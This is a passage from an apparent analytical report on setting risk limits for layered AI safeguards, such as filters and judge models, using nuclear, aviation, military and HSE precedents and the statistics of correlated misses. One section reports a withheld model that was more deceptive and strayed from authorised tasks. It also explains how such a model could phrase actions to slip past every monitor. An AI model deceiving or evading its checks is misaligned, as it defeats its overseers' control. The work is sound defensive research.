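The third design is the US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012). It combines severity and probability into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. It defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The level therefore determines who has to make the decision, and that person can either accept the risk or call for more mitigation.

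Under the 2015 acquisition instruction, a programme manager could accept medium and low risks. Serious risks went to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and high risks to the top acquisition official of the service concerned. The responsible official had to accept the risk before anyone was exposed to it. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) has since replaced the instruction's enclosure on systems engineering.

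AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* reproduces two more conditions from the standard. A representative of the system's users has to agree formally before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. If accidents or field experience show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought, the responsible official has to accept it again at its revised level.

Both conditions would be useful for AI systems. The company that runs the hospital agent gains from the agent's work, while patients and clinicians bear most of the harm when a record disappears, so their agreement checks the company's judgement. Acceptance should be repeated because a new version of a safeguard can have a very different miss rate, as the Claude Sonnet judge did in Yang's tests. An acceptance based on one version should lapse when the supplier switches to another.

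The weakness of these rules is that a risk can be assigned the wrong level. If an analyst multiplies miss rates and gets 1% when the true joint miss rate is 5.5%, the error may lower a serious risk to medium and pass the decision to a more junior official, who has no reason to question the level. Local rules can also change the levels. A U.S. Air Force supplement for one of its test complexes relabels the military standard's serious risks as medium, a level that the head of the responsible group or division can approve. The supplement requires a review of those risks every two years, or whenever the system is modified. The standard allows such changes to its definitions and matrix only with formal approval, and an AI company that writes its own tiers would need a similar restriction.

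### What the frontier AI frameworks require

The rules for the most capable AI models also have tiers, but developers mostly set them by what a model can do. The main ones date from 2025:

| Framework | What sets the tier | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Mainly the model's capabilities | That each serious risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
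| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, May 2025 | Capability thresholds | For misuse, layers of defence that stand up to expert attack |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability | That safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

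The EU Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory defines measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. Its safety margin must allow for errors in the assessment, later gains in capability, and the possibility that someone will circumvent or disable the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

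None of these four texts makes release depend on evidence that the safeguards fail independently, or on a measured correlation between their failures. Anthropic's version came closest to addressing the problem. It called for a series of layers, each meant to catch what the earlier ones missed, but it did not require Anthropic to measure how often the later layers did so. Under the EU Code, a signatory could widen its safety margin to allow for correlated failures, but it could also carelessly multiply miss rates and add a margin to the result.

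When skilled attackers test the assembled stack, as Anthropic's version demanded, their success rate reflects any correlation between the layers. A defender of the frameworks could therefore argue that independence is the wrong thing to require. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support that argument, because their stacks let through more than separate tests had implied, and only an attack on the whole system could have revealed it. But attackers who find nothing in a few hundred attempts have ruled out only fairly high joint miss rates. A developer claiming a much lower rate has to argue from the separate layers, and that argument needs evidence of independence. A test of the whole stack also doesn't show which layer to replace.

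Developers revise these frameworks often. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around regular risk reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the threats and the company's safeguards fit together. A joint miss rate would belong in such a report. An operator who relies on a developer's framework should check which version applies to the model and whether the developer has published any results for the layers combined.

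The frameworks do have one easily recognised response, which is to withhold the model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

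In the terms used here, this was a redesign. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI weighs correlation between safeguards. But the behaviour would affect both parts of the calculation. A model that strays from its authorised tasks proposes more dangerous actions, which raises the number of demands. A deceptive model may also word those actions so that they look harmless to every check that reads them, which raises the joint miss rate. Adding another judge would do little to reduce either. Withholding the release removes all the demands that outside users would have created, but any staff who keep using the model internally still depend on the safeguards around it.

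### A four-step rule

An operator can combine these precedents into one rule, although the combined rule is not a published standard. The operator works through the steps in order and stops at the first that applies.

1. **Accept** if the joint failure is tolerable, even at the high end of the estimated range.
2. **Monitor** if the range includes both tolerable and intolerable values, and waiting for better evidence is cheap and reversible.
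3. **Diversify** if a different safeguard would bring the risk within the limit.
4. **Redesign** in every other case, or withhold the system until a redesign is possible.

The first step follows the NRC's tests for failures that are not risk significant or whose consequences are acceptable, and adds the military's requirement that a named person of the right seniority make the decision. The third step follows the NRC's requirement for a diverse means. The fourth follows the FAA's rule, which requires a design change when no acceptable argument is left. The second step has the weakest precedent. The military's repeated acceptance and the NRC's example of the leaking pipe both rely on later evidence, but neither body offers monitoring as a general alternative to fixing a problem.

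The table applies the rule to four agents, assuming for illustration that the operator will tolerate an expected harm of $20,000 a year.

| Agent and its checks | Exposure per year | Expected yearly harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidies test files (filter and judge) | $5,000 | $275 | Accept |
| Edits a website that keeps every old version (filter and judge) | $1 million | $5,000 to $26,000 | Monitor |
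| Approves refunds that nobody can recall (two judges) | $600,000 | $31,000 | Diversify |
| Alters hospital records (filter and judge) | $10 million | $550,000 | Redesign |

The test-file agent would be tolerable even without safeguards. For the website agent, Yang's range for a filter and a judge is 0.5% to 2.6%, which extends both below and above the limit. If the agent proposes 1,000 dangerous edits a year, and each one that gets through costs $1,000 to fix, waiting three months would cost at most about $6,500. In that time the operator would expect about one failure at the low end of the range and six or seven at the high end. The operator could then tell the two ends apart, but not values near the limit.

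The refund agent relies on two judges that, like Yang's, jointly miss 5.2% of dangerous actions. Replacing one of them with a filter could cut the joint miss rate to about 1.25% and the expected harm to $7,500. If the rate fell only to 2.6%, the expected harm would be about $15,600. The operator should measure the new pair on dangerous refunds, because Yang's filter did much worse on kinds of action that its rules weren't written for.

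To see whether another safeguard could be enough, the operator can divide the limit on expected harm by the present expected harm. If the harmful actions that the current safeguards miss are about equally harmful, the result is the largest share of them that the new safeguard may let through. For the hospital agent, this is $20,000 divided by $550,000, or 3.6%, so a third check would have to stop more than 96% of the actions that got past the first two. Few checks are likely to be that good on the hardest cases. But if backups cut the cost of each failure from $500,000 to $5,000, the expected harm would fall to $5,500 with the existing checks.

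One objection to the order of the steps is that redesign should come first. Under the Department of Defense's standard, engineers should eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the risk only where they cannot. The objection is right when the redesign is easy. If the agent never needs permission to delete records, the operator should remove that permission before measuring anything. The four steps are a minimum, so the operator is free to make a better fix sooner. Putting redesign first in every case would be excessive, because the operator would have to rebuild even the agent that tidies test files.

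Monitoring is also the easiest step to abuse. An operator who dislikes the cost of a new safeguard can always say that more evidence is coming. The operator therefore has to set a deadline and specify what finding would change the decision. If the deadline passes and the range still extends both above and below the limit, the operator should assume the risk is at the high end and move to the third step.

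The rule needs one exception for catastrophic harm, because a low probability can make the expected cost small. A disaster that costs $1 billion and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of only $10,000 a year, so it would pass the first step. For such harms, the operator should follow aviation practice and count safeguards as one unless good evidence shows they are independent. If the failure of that one safeguard could cause the disaster, the operator has to diversify or redesign rather than accept or monitor the risk, even if the probability is low.

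## Setting the threshold for each response

The limit of $20,000 a year in the last example was an illustration. An operator can partly justify a real limit by calculating when a different safeguard is worth buying and when more evidence is worth waiting for. When people may die or a loss is permanent, calculation is not enough and somebody has to choose a number, as regulators have done for decades.

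### When a different safeguard pays for itself

If harm has a price, diversifying is worth its cost when

exposure × (old joint miss rate − new joint miss rate) > yearly cost

The yearly cost should include any useful work that extra false alarms block. If the actions that get through are more harmful than average, the operator should compare the expected harm before and after the change instead.

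Suppose a filter and a judge each miss 10% of dangerous actions, so that their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. For $60,000 a year, the operator can replace the judge with another check that also misses 10%, but independently of the filter. The new joint miss rate is 1%, so the change removes 0.09φ. Setting the harm avoided equal to the cost gives the lowest correlation at which the change breaks even:

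critical φ = yearly cost / (0.09 × exposure)

| Exposure per year | Critical φ | Harm avoided per year if φ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 1.33 (never pays) | $22,500 |
| $1 million | 0.67 | $45,000 |
| $2 million | 0.33 | $90,000 |
| $10 million | 0.067 | $450,000 |

φ cannot exceed 1, so this replacement never pays for itself if exposure is below about $667,000. At $10 million it pays even if the correlation is barely detectable. A company that told all its teams to diversify whenever φ exceeded 0.3 would waste money on its minor systems and leave its most dangerous ones exposed. No single correlation threshold suits every severity.

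The critical φ also depends on the miss rates. For any pair of safeguards it is

critical φ = (yearly cost / exposure + new joint miss rate − p₁·p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

If the filter and both judges each missed only 1%, the critical φ at an exposure of $10 million would be 0.61 instead of 0.067. Correlation multiplies the joint miss rate by a larger factor when that rate is low, but less harm remains to be avoided. A weaker replacement also raises the critical φ. If the replacement check misses 20% of actions, independently of the filter, the new joint miss rate is 2% and the critical φ at $10 million is 0.18.

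This test and a fixed limit can lead to different decisions. Replacing one of the refund agent's two judges with a filter would avoid about $23,500 of harm a year, so at $60,000 it would not pay for itself. But the agent's expected harm of $31,000 is over the $20,000 limit, and an operator who keeps to the limit would have to spend more than $2.50 for each dollar of harm avoided. That could still be the right decision if customers bear the losses.

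### When more evidence is worth waiting for

Doctors must often choose whether to leave a patient alone, treat at once or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, showed that the test is worth doing only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely to justify treatment. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because the disease would be likely enough to justify treatment even after a negative result.

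The cost of a test brings the thresholds closer together and can leave no range in which testing is worthwhile. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013) calculated thresholds for rural Burkina Faso in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* In the rainy season, malaria caused about 25% of fevers in patients aged five or over. When they counted only deaths, a rapid test was worth doing if the probability of malaria was between 3% and 61%, so a nurse should test these patients. But when they put a price on everything, the test was worth at most €0.64, less than the €0.71 it cost. For younger children the probability of malaria was 63%, far above a test-treatment threshold of about 3%, so the nurse should treat them all without testing.

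To find the thresholds, let B be the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H the net harm of treating someone who is not. Without a test, the doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds H / (H + B). Let Se be the share of ill people whom the test identifies correctly, and Sp the share of healthy people whom it identifies correctly. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for a free test. With a cost c for the test, they become

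testing threshold = ((1−Sp)·H + c) / ((1−Sp)·H + Se·B)

test-treatment threshold = (Sp·H − c) / (Sp·H + (1−Se)·B)

For the operator, the disease corresponds to a strong correlation between the safeguards, the treatment to diversifying, and the test to collecting more evidence. Suppose exposure is $2 million, the independent replacement still costs $60,000, and the operator believes that φ is either 0 or 0.5. If φ is 0.5, diversifying avoids $90,000 of harm, so B is $30,000 after subtracting the replacement's cost. If φ is 0, diversifying avoids no harm, so H is the $60,000 cost. Without more evidence, the operator should diversify only if the probability that φ is 0.5 is above 67%.

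For $5,000, the operator can test whether the safeguards' failures are correlated by labelling another 100 dangerous actions and running both safeguards on them. Both would miss about one of these actions if their failures are independent, and five or six if they are correlated. If the operator treats three or more joint misses as a sign of correlation, the conclusion will be right about 92% of the time in either case. The formulas then give thresholds of 30% and 87%, and the test is worth running between them. If the test were free, the thresholds would be 15% and 96%. At $16,800 they would meet at 67%, and there would be no reason to test.

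If labelling takes three months and φ is 0.5, waiting also leaves the operator without the better stack for a quarter of the year. With costs and benefits counted over one year, this delay narrows the range of probabilities that favours monitoring to between 35% and 78%. An operator who puts the chance of a strong correlation at about 50% should therefore monitor, while one who puts it at 90% should diversify at once.

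Thresholds set by intuition may differ greatly from calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues report that the calculated threshold for treating one form of tuberculosis was a probability of 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors mind harm they cause more than harm they fail to prevent. Operators may have the same bias, since a false alarm from a new safeguard seems more their doing than a missed attack does. The doctors may also have been weighing real drawbacks that the calculations left out. An operator whose intuition disagrees with the formula should find out why before following either.

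### Limits that price does not set

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses prices only within limits. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, risks fall into three bands. HSE rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances. A tolerable risk may continue if the people responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action. For risks of death, HSE gives four boundaries:

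| Boundary | Yearly probability | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable, for any individual | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | It is tiny beside the average background risk of death, about 1 in 100 |
| Unacceptable for workers | Above 1 in 1,000 | HSE's earlier work on nuclear power, with activities that are hard to control in mind |
| Unacceptable for the public | Above 1 in 10,000 | Ten times stricter, for people who have the risk imposed on them |
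| Unacceptable for an accident that kills 50 or more | Above 1 in 5,000 | A risk that ministers had judged just tolerable |

The last number comes from a decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where investigators estimated the danger to people living around the industrial plants. Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE warns that the resulting limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit risks such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It would be even less suitable for an AI agent.

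The earlier work on nuclear power also began with a public process, the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended that the public see how nuclear risks compare with others, and HSE published the comparison in 1988. The numbers therefore combine comparisons with other risks, expert judgement and political decisions. HSE calls them guidelines and says that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries are much safer than the limits require. For instance, about one worker in 13,000 died in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) in 1999/2000.

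Public concern can prompt regulation even when the measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies offering adventure activities, although the historical risk of death was low. According to HSE, this was because society expects very high standards from organisations that look after young people.

In the tolerable band, the main rule is that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE traces this principle to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. It has no formula for "grossly", but some of its divisions use rules of thumb based on its evidence to the Sizewell inquiry. Under these, a company should adopt a measure that costs up to three times its benefit for risks to workers, up to twice for low risks to the public and up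 to ten times for high ones. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) adds that a company's ability to pay is irrelevant.

An operator can apply such a factor by multiplying the avoided harm by it in the formula for critical φ. At an exposure of $1 million, a factor of 3 lowers the critical φ from 0.67 to 0.22, and a factor of 10 lowers it to 0.067. At $500,000, diversifying never paid for itself without a factor, but a factor of 3 justifies it once φ exceeds 0.44. The refund agent's new filter would cost about 2.6 times the harm it avoids, so it would be required under a factor of 3 but not 2.

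The "grossly disproportionate" test is in dispute. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) notes that in 2011 the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking only what is proportionate to the risk. Nail's law firm had proposed almost the same wording to the taskforce. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government instead promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry. The existing test deliberately favours safety when costs and benefits are close, and a simple test of proportionality might not.

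The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 limits how much a change to a nuclear plant may add to the plant's risk. If the change raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year, the NRC will normally consider it without a calculation of the plant's total risk. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year, the plant's total core damage frequency must be below about one in 10,000 per year. The NRC does not normally consider larger increases. The limits for a large early release of radioactivity are ten times lower.

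NRC staff derived the figures from safety goals that the agency's commissioners adopted in 1986. Under one goal, a plant should add no more than a tenth of one percent to its neighbours' risk of dying promptly in an accident. In 2011, according to the NRC, the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to modify the risk guidance for new reactors. An AI operator could copy the structure without the numbers, allowing small increases in risk freely and larger ones only in systems whose total risk is low.

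### Risk matrices and diversity scores

Many organisations set thresholds with a risk matrix, a table that combines bands of probability and severity into levels such as medium and high. The US military's safety standard includes one. In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. He also found that decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones if the most frequent harms tend to be the least severe.

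Suppose a risk matrix has probability bands of 1–10% and 10–100% a year and severity bands of $10,000–$100,000 and $100,000–$1 million, and rates a risk as high only if it falls in the top band for both. A 12% chance of losing $120,000 is then high, with an expected loss of $14,400, while a 9% chance of losing $900,000 is only medium, although its expected loss is $81,000. The matrix can also hide the effect of correlation between layers. If a dangerous action happens about once a year and correlation raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%, the probability stays in the 1–10% band.

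Later writers have mostly tried to improve risk matrices. In 2012 E. S. Levine argued for logarithmic scales, on which the top of each band is the same multiple of its bottom, and in 2015 Nijs Jan Duijm recommended plotting risks on continuous scales. Logarithmic bands make the levels more consistent, but the bands in the example are already logarithmic and still rank the two risks in the wrong order. A matrix is good enough for deciding which of 50 systems to look at first. An operator who has estimates of frequency, joint miss rate and harm should compare those directly with the limit.

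NUREG/CR-7007, a 2010 NRC research report, includes a method for scoring how diverse a nuclear plant's control systems are. The NRC warns that the method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only evidence that a system is diverse enough. A minimum score would therefore have an unknown relation to how often the systems fail together. The same applies to any diversity score that an AI company might invent for its safeguards, until somebody checks it against measured joint misses.

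### Numerical limits for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) asks whether developers of the most capable AI models should adopt numerical limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability of a given amount of harm.

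Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. The thresholds address harm to society directly. They let a company treat cyberattacks and biological weapons alike, so it can spend its safety budget where the money does the most good, and they leave the company free to choose its safeguards. Setting a limit in advance also prevents the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

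The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers don't understand well why models fail, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to inform decisions but not determine them.

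Choosing the level is also difficult. Regulators have based it on the risks people accept in daily life, the levels used in other industries, or a comparison of costs and benefits. Copying other industries gives little guidance, because in a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, since it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify.

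Developers have made little progress towards numerical limits since 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance because it referred only to "severe public safety risks". Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that capability thresholds were still the usual approach. They object that these thresholds omit external factors, such as who might attack, and that safeguards are harder to justify without a specific accident scenario.

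Recent research has concentrated on better estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting limits with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events in which the probability of each depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that simpler models often treat factors as independent or only weakly correlated. In a Bayesian network, the chance that a later stage of an attack succeeds can depend on an earlier stage, and the chance that a judge misses something could likewise be higher when a filter has missed it. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues say that experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones. They also report no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Nuclear risk methods assume that engineers can list in advance how a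 system might fail, which is unrealistic for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting.

These objections are much stronger for rare catastrophes than for ordinary agents. The operator of the refund agent can count its dangerous proposals, measure how often the checks miss the same ones, and look up what each mistaken refund cost. A numerical limit is therefore reasonable for that agent, provided the operator updates the counts when the agent's work changes. No comparable counts exist for an AI-assisted biological attack, so an estimate might meet a numerical limit only because somebody guessed low. The aviation rule, which treats safeguards as one until there is good evidence that they are independent, depends less on an accurate estimate.

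### The estimate or its upper bound

For the website agent, the best estimate of the joint miss rate, 1.25%, gives an expected harm of $12,500 a year, which is within the $20,000 limit. The upper end of the range gives $26,000, which exceeds it, so the decision depends on which figure the operator uses.

The NRC considers common-cause failures in digital controls too unlikely to be among the events a plant must be designed to withstand, so it uses best estimates when it analyses them. Bäckström and colleagues describe how excessive caution can mislead. If one pump in a nuclear plant fails and the analyst assumes every similar pump has failed too, the model no longer shows any benefit from having several pumps, which makes it harder to decide which safety improvements to pay for.

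For AI safeguards, the upper bound is usually the better choice for deciding whether to accept a risk, as in the four-step rule. If an operator tests 129 dangerous actions and finds no joint misses, the best estimate is zero, so any exposure would look safe. The upper bound is 2.8%, or $280,000 a year at an exposure of $10 million. Testing 1,000 actions without a joint miss would lower that to about $37,000, so using the upper bound gives operators a reason to test more. If the best estimate were used instead, operators could benefit from testing too little to find a joint miss. The best estimate is more useful for comparing two possible improvements, because the upper bound could rank them in the wrong order if it is more cautious about one than the other.

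### Permanent harm and the people who bear it

HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations, but it doesn't say how much stricter. One simple method is to give permanent harm extra weight. Suppose the operator with the $2 million exposure counts each dollar of permanent loss as three. If φ is 0.5, the benefit of diversifying rises from $30,000 to $210,000. With the same three-month test, monitoring is then the best choice only if the probability of a strong correlation is between 6% and 42%, instead of between 35% and 78%. An operator who thinks the probability is 50% should therefore diversify immediately. The choice of factor is a value judgement, even if the operator chooses a factor of one, which gives permanent harm no extra weight.

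A limit on total harm also doesn't account for how the harm is shared. An expected loss of $20,000 might mean $20 for each of a thousand customers, or a one in ten chance that a single patient suffers $200,000 of harm. To address this, HSE sets limits for individuals as well as for large accidents. Regulators may also protect some groups more than others. Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. The operator of the hospital agent could cap the risk to any one patient, with a lower cap for patients whose treatment depends on an up-to-date record.

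### Who sets the limit, and how to keep it from moving

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits for AI, because the public bears much of the risk. But people still disagree about who should set limits in the nuclear industry, which has decades of practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the UK government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. The government agreed that the nuclear industry had become too cautious and promised that a panel of experts would clarify HSE's bands for the industry by June 2026. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

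If an ordinary AI agent has no official limit to follow, the operator's senior managers have to choose one, preferably with people who would bear the harm, and record it before anyone tests the safeguards. Recording it early prevents them from changing the limit to fit the result, but it also makes skewing the result more tempting. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting the estimate into parts and giving each to a different person, so that nobody can easily manipulate the total.

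A limit on risk can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Some AI developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what already exists, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each increase looks small but the total keeps growing. If each version of an agent is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth update could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Developers can prevent this by comparing every version with the same fixed limit.

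The scope of the limit matters as much as its size. A company that allows $20,000 of expected harm per agent can double the total it allows by splitting one agent into two. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI company can likewise set one limit for all the agents that handle the same records.

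Limits sometimes need to change, and HSE expects them to as knowledge and public expectations develop. To prevent changes from being used to excuse a failure, the operator can require approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the system's release, and apply the new limit only to later decisions. A system that failed under the old limit would then have to pass a fresh test under the new one.

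## Carrying out monitoring, diversification and redesign

Under the four-step rule, the operator monitors the website agent, gives the refund agent a different safeguard and redesigns the hospital agent. Any of these measures can fail to reduce the risk. The operator might keep logs that never show a joint miss, buy a second judge that misses the same actions as the first, or put a waiting period on deletions but overlook a way to bypass it.

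### What a monitoring plan records

A monitoring plan needs good records as well as a deadline and the finding that would change the decision. The operator of the website agent should keep four records.

| Record | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | Every dangerous action found, including those that a safeguard stopped | The number to divide the joint misses by |
| Joint misses | Each dangerous action that ran, how someone discovered it and what harm it did | The joint miss rate, and whether failures do more harm than expected |
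| Shared parts | The base model, supplier, server, inputs and maintainers of each safeguard | Spotting a new common cause before it produces a failure |
| Versions | The model that answered each call, and the date of every change to rules or instructions | Knowing which results still apply |

Joint misses are the hardest to record because neither check raises an alarm. Random audits rarely find them. Suppose the website agent proposes 100,000 edits a year, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and 1.25% of those get past both the filter and the judge. About 12 dangerous edits then run, along with about 99,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who reads a random 1,000 of the edits that ran has about a 12% chance of seeing at least one dangerous edit.

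Reviewers do better if they concentrate on edits that could do serious harm, such as deletions and permission changes. They can also work backwards from damage, starting with customer complaints or pages that someone had to restore. The operator can plant known dangerous actions in a copy of the system, where they do no harm. This gives an exact count of demands, but only for the kinds of action someone thought to plant, so the operator still needs the audits.

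The reviewers need checking too. If the operator slips ten invented joint misses into the log and the reviewers spot six, they are probably finding about 60% of the real joint misses, provided the invented cases are as hard to recognise as the real ones.

### How many demands are enough

The earlier formula for the highest joint miss rate consistent with zero joint misses also gives the number of demands to collect. A limit concerns only how high the rate could be, so the operator can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, instead of the 2.5% used earlier for two-sided intervals. To show that the rate is below q, the operator then needs n demands without a joint miss, where

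n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

About 300 demands without a joint miss show, with 95% confidence, that the joint miss rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Each demand is a dangerous action, so if one in 100 of the agent's proposed actions is dangerous, the agent has to propose about 30,000 actions to produce 300 demands.

Each joint miss raises the number of demands needed to show that the rate is below 1%:

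| Joint misses found | Demands needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The operator has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 299 demands, finds one joint miss and then extends the test to 473 gets two chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1%, this raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and every further extension raises it further.

For the website agent, the limit of $20,000 and the exposure of $1 million allow a joint miss rate of 2%. The agent produces about 250 demands in three months, so the operator could write down this plan:

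| Joint misses in 250 demands | Highest rate consistent with the count | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | Accept |
| 1 | 1.9% | Accept |
| 2 or more | 2.5% or higher | Diversify |

This plan is strict. If the true rate is 2.6%, the operator has about a 1% chance of wrongly accepting it. But if the rate is 0.5%, there is a 36% chance of two or more joint misses, which would lead the operator to buy a safeguard the agent does not need. Waiting six months and accepting up to four joint misses in 500 demands would lower that chance to about 11%. The longer wait could also cost up to $13,000 in harm, compared with $6,500 for three months, so the choice depends on the price of the new safeguard.

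Two other findings should end the plan early. If a supplier replaces the model behind the judge, the count restarts at zero. If one failure does far more harm than the plan assumed, the operator should recalculate the risk at once instead of waiting for another.

Monitoring has gone wrong when the deadline keeps moving. Another sign is a long run of reports with no joint misses from an operator who plants no test actions and does no audits. Those reports would look the same whatever the joint miss rate was.

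### Why agreement can hide a shared miss

Logging only the actions on which the safeguards disagree reduces the work of monitoring, but it misses dangerous actions that they all approve. Suppose that, of 10,000 actions, the filter and the judge both approve 9,700, both block 150 and disagree about the other 150. The log would contain the same 150 actions whether none of the 9,700 approved actions was dangerous or 100 were.

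In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana test two models for shared errors by giving them pairs of opposite statements. The test catches a shared error only if both models accept both statements. It misses shared flips, in which both models accept a false statement, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and reject its opposite. Someone who does not know which statement is true sees two consistent models in agreement. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts can show how many shared flips there are, because swapping the answer key would turn a shared success into a shared mistake without changing any recorded verdict.

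Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. When they paired probes from different models, disagreement between the two exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, because the other probe made the rest too.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for judges that give scores. An error common to all the judges remains after averaging and looks like consensus, while unrelated errors produce plenty of disagreement but largely cancel out. The risk can therefore be high when the log shows little disagreement and low when it shows a lot. Distinguishing high risk from low takes either evidence from outside the judges, such as a human label or a record of what the action did, or an extra assumption about how the judges err.

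Disagreements are still worth reviewing, because at least one safeguard is wrong in each. Confidence scores can also help reviewers choose which approvals to check. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the statements that both probes accepted by how close the probes came to rejecting them. In the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% overall. An operator could send reviewers the judge's least certain approvals. It could also include a random sample, because a safeguard may be confident about the mistakes it shares with another.

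### Nine judges with about two votes

To diversify, an operator may first consider buying more judges from more companies. Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three datasets, the judges either decided whether one sentence follows from another or chose the more likely of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge was counted as wrong if its answer differed from the most common label.

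To find out how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k−1)φ) / k times that of a single judge. Averaging n independent judges would divide the variance by n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

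On the main dataset the average φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 independent votes. As the number of judges, k, grows, this number approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

| Judges | Effective votes at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

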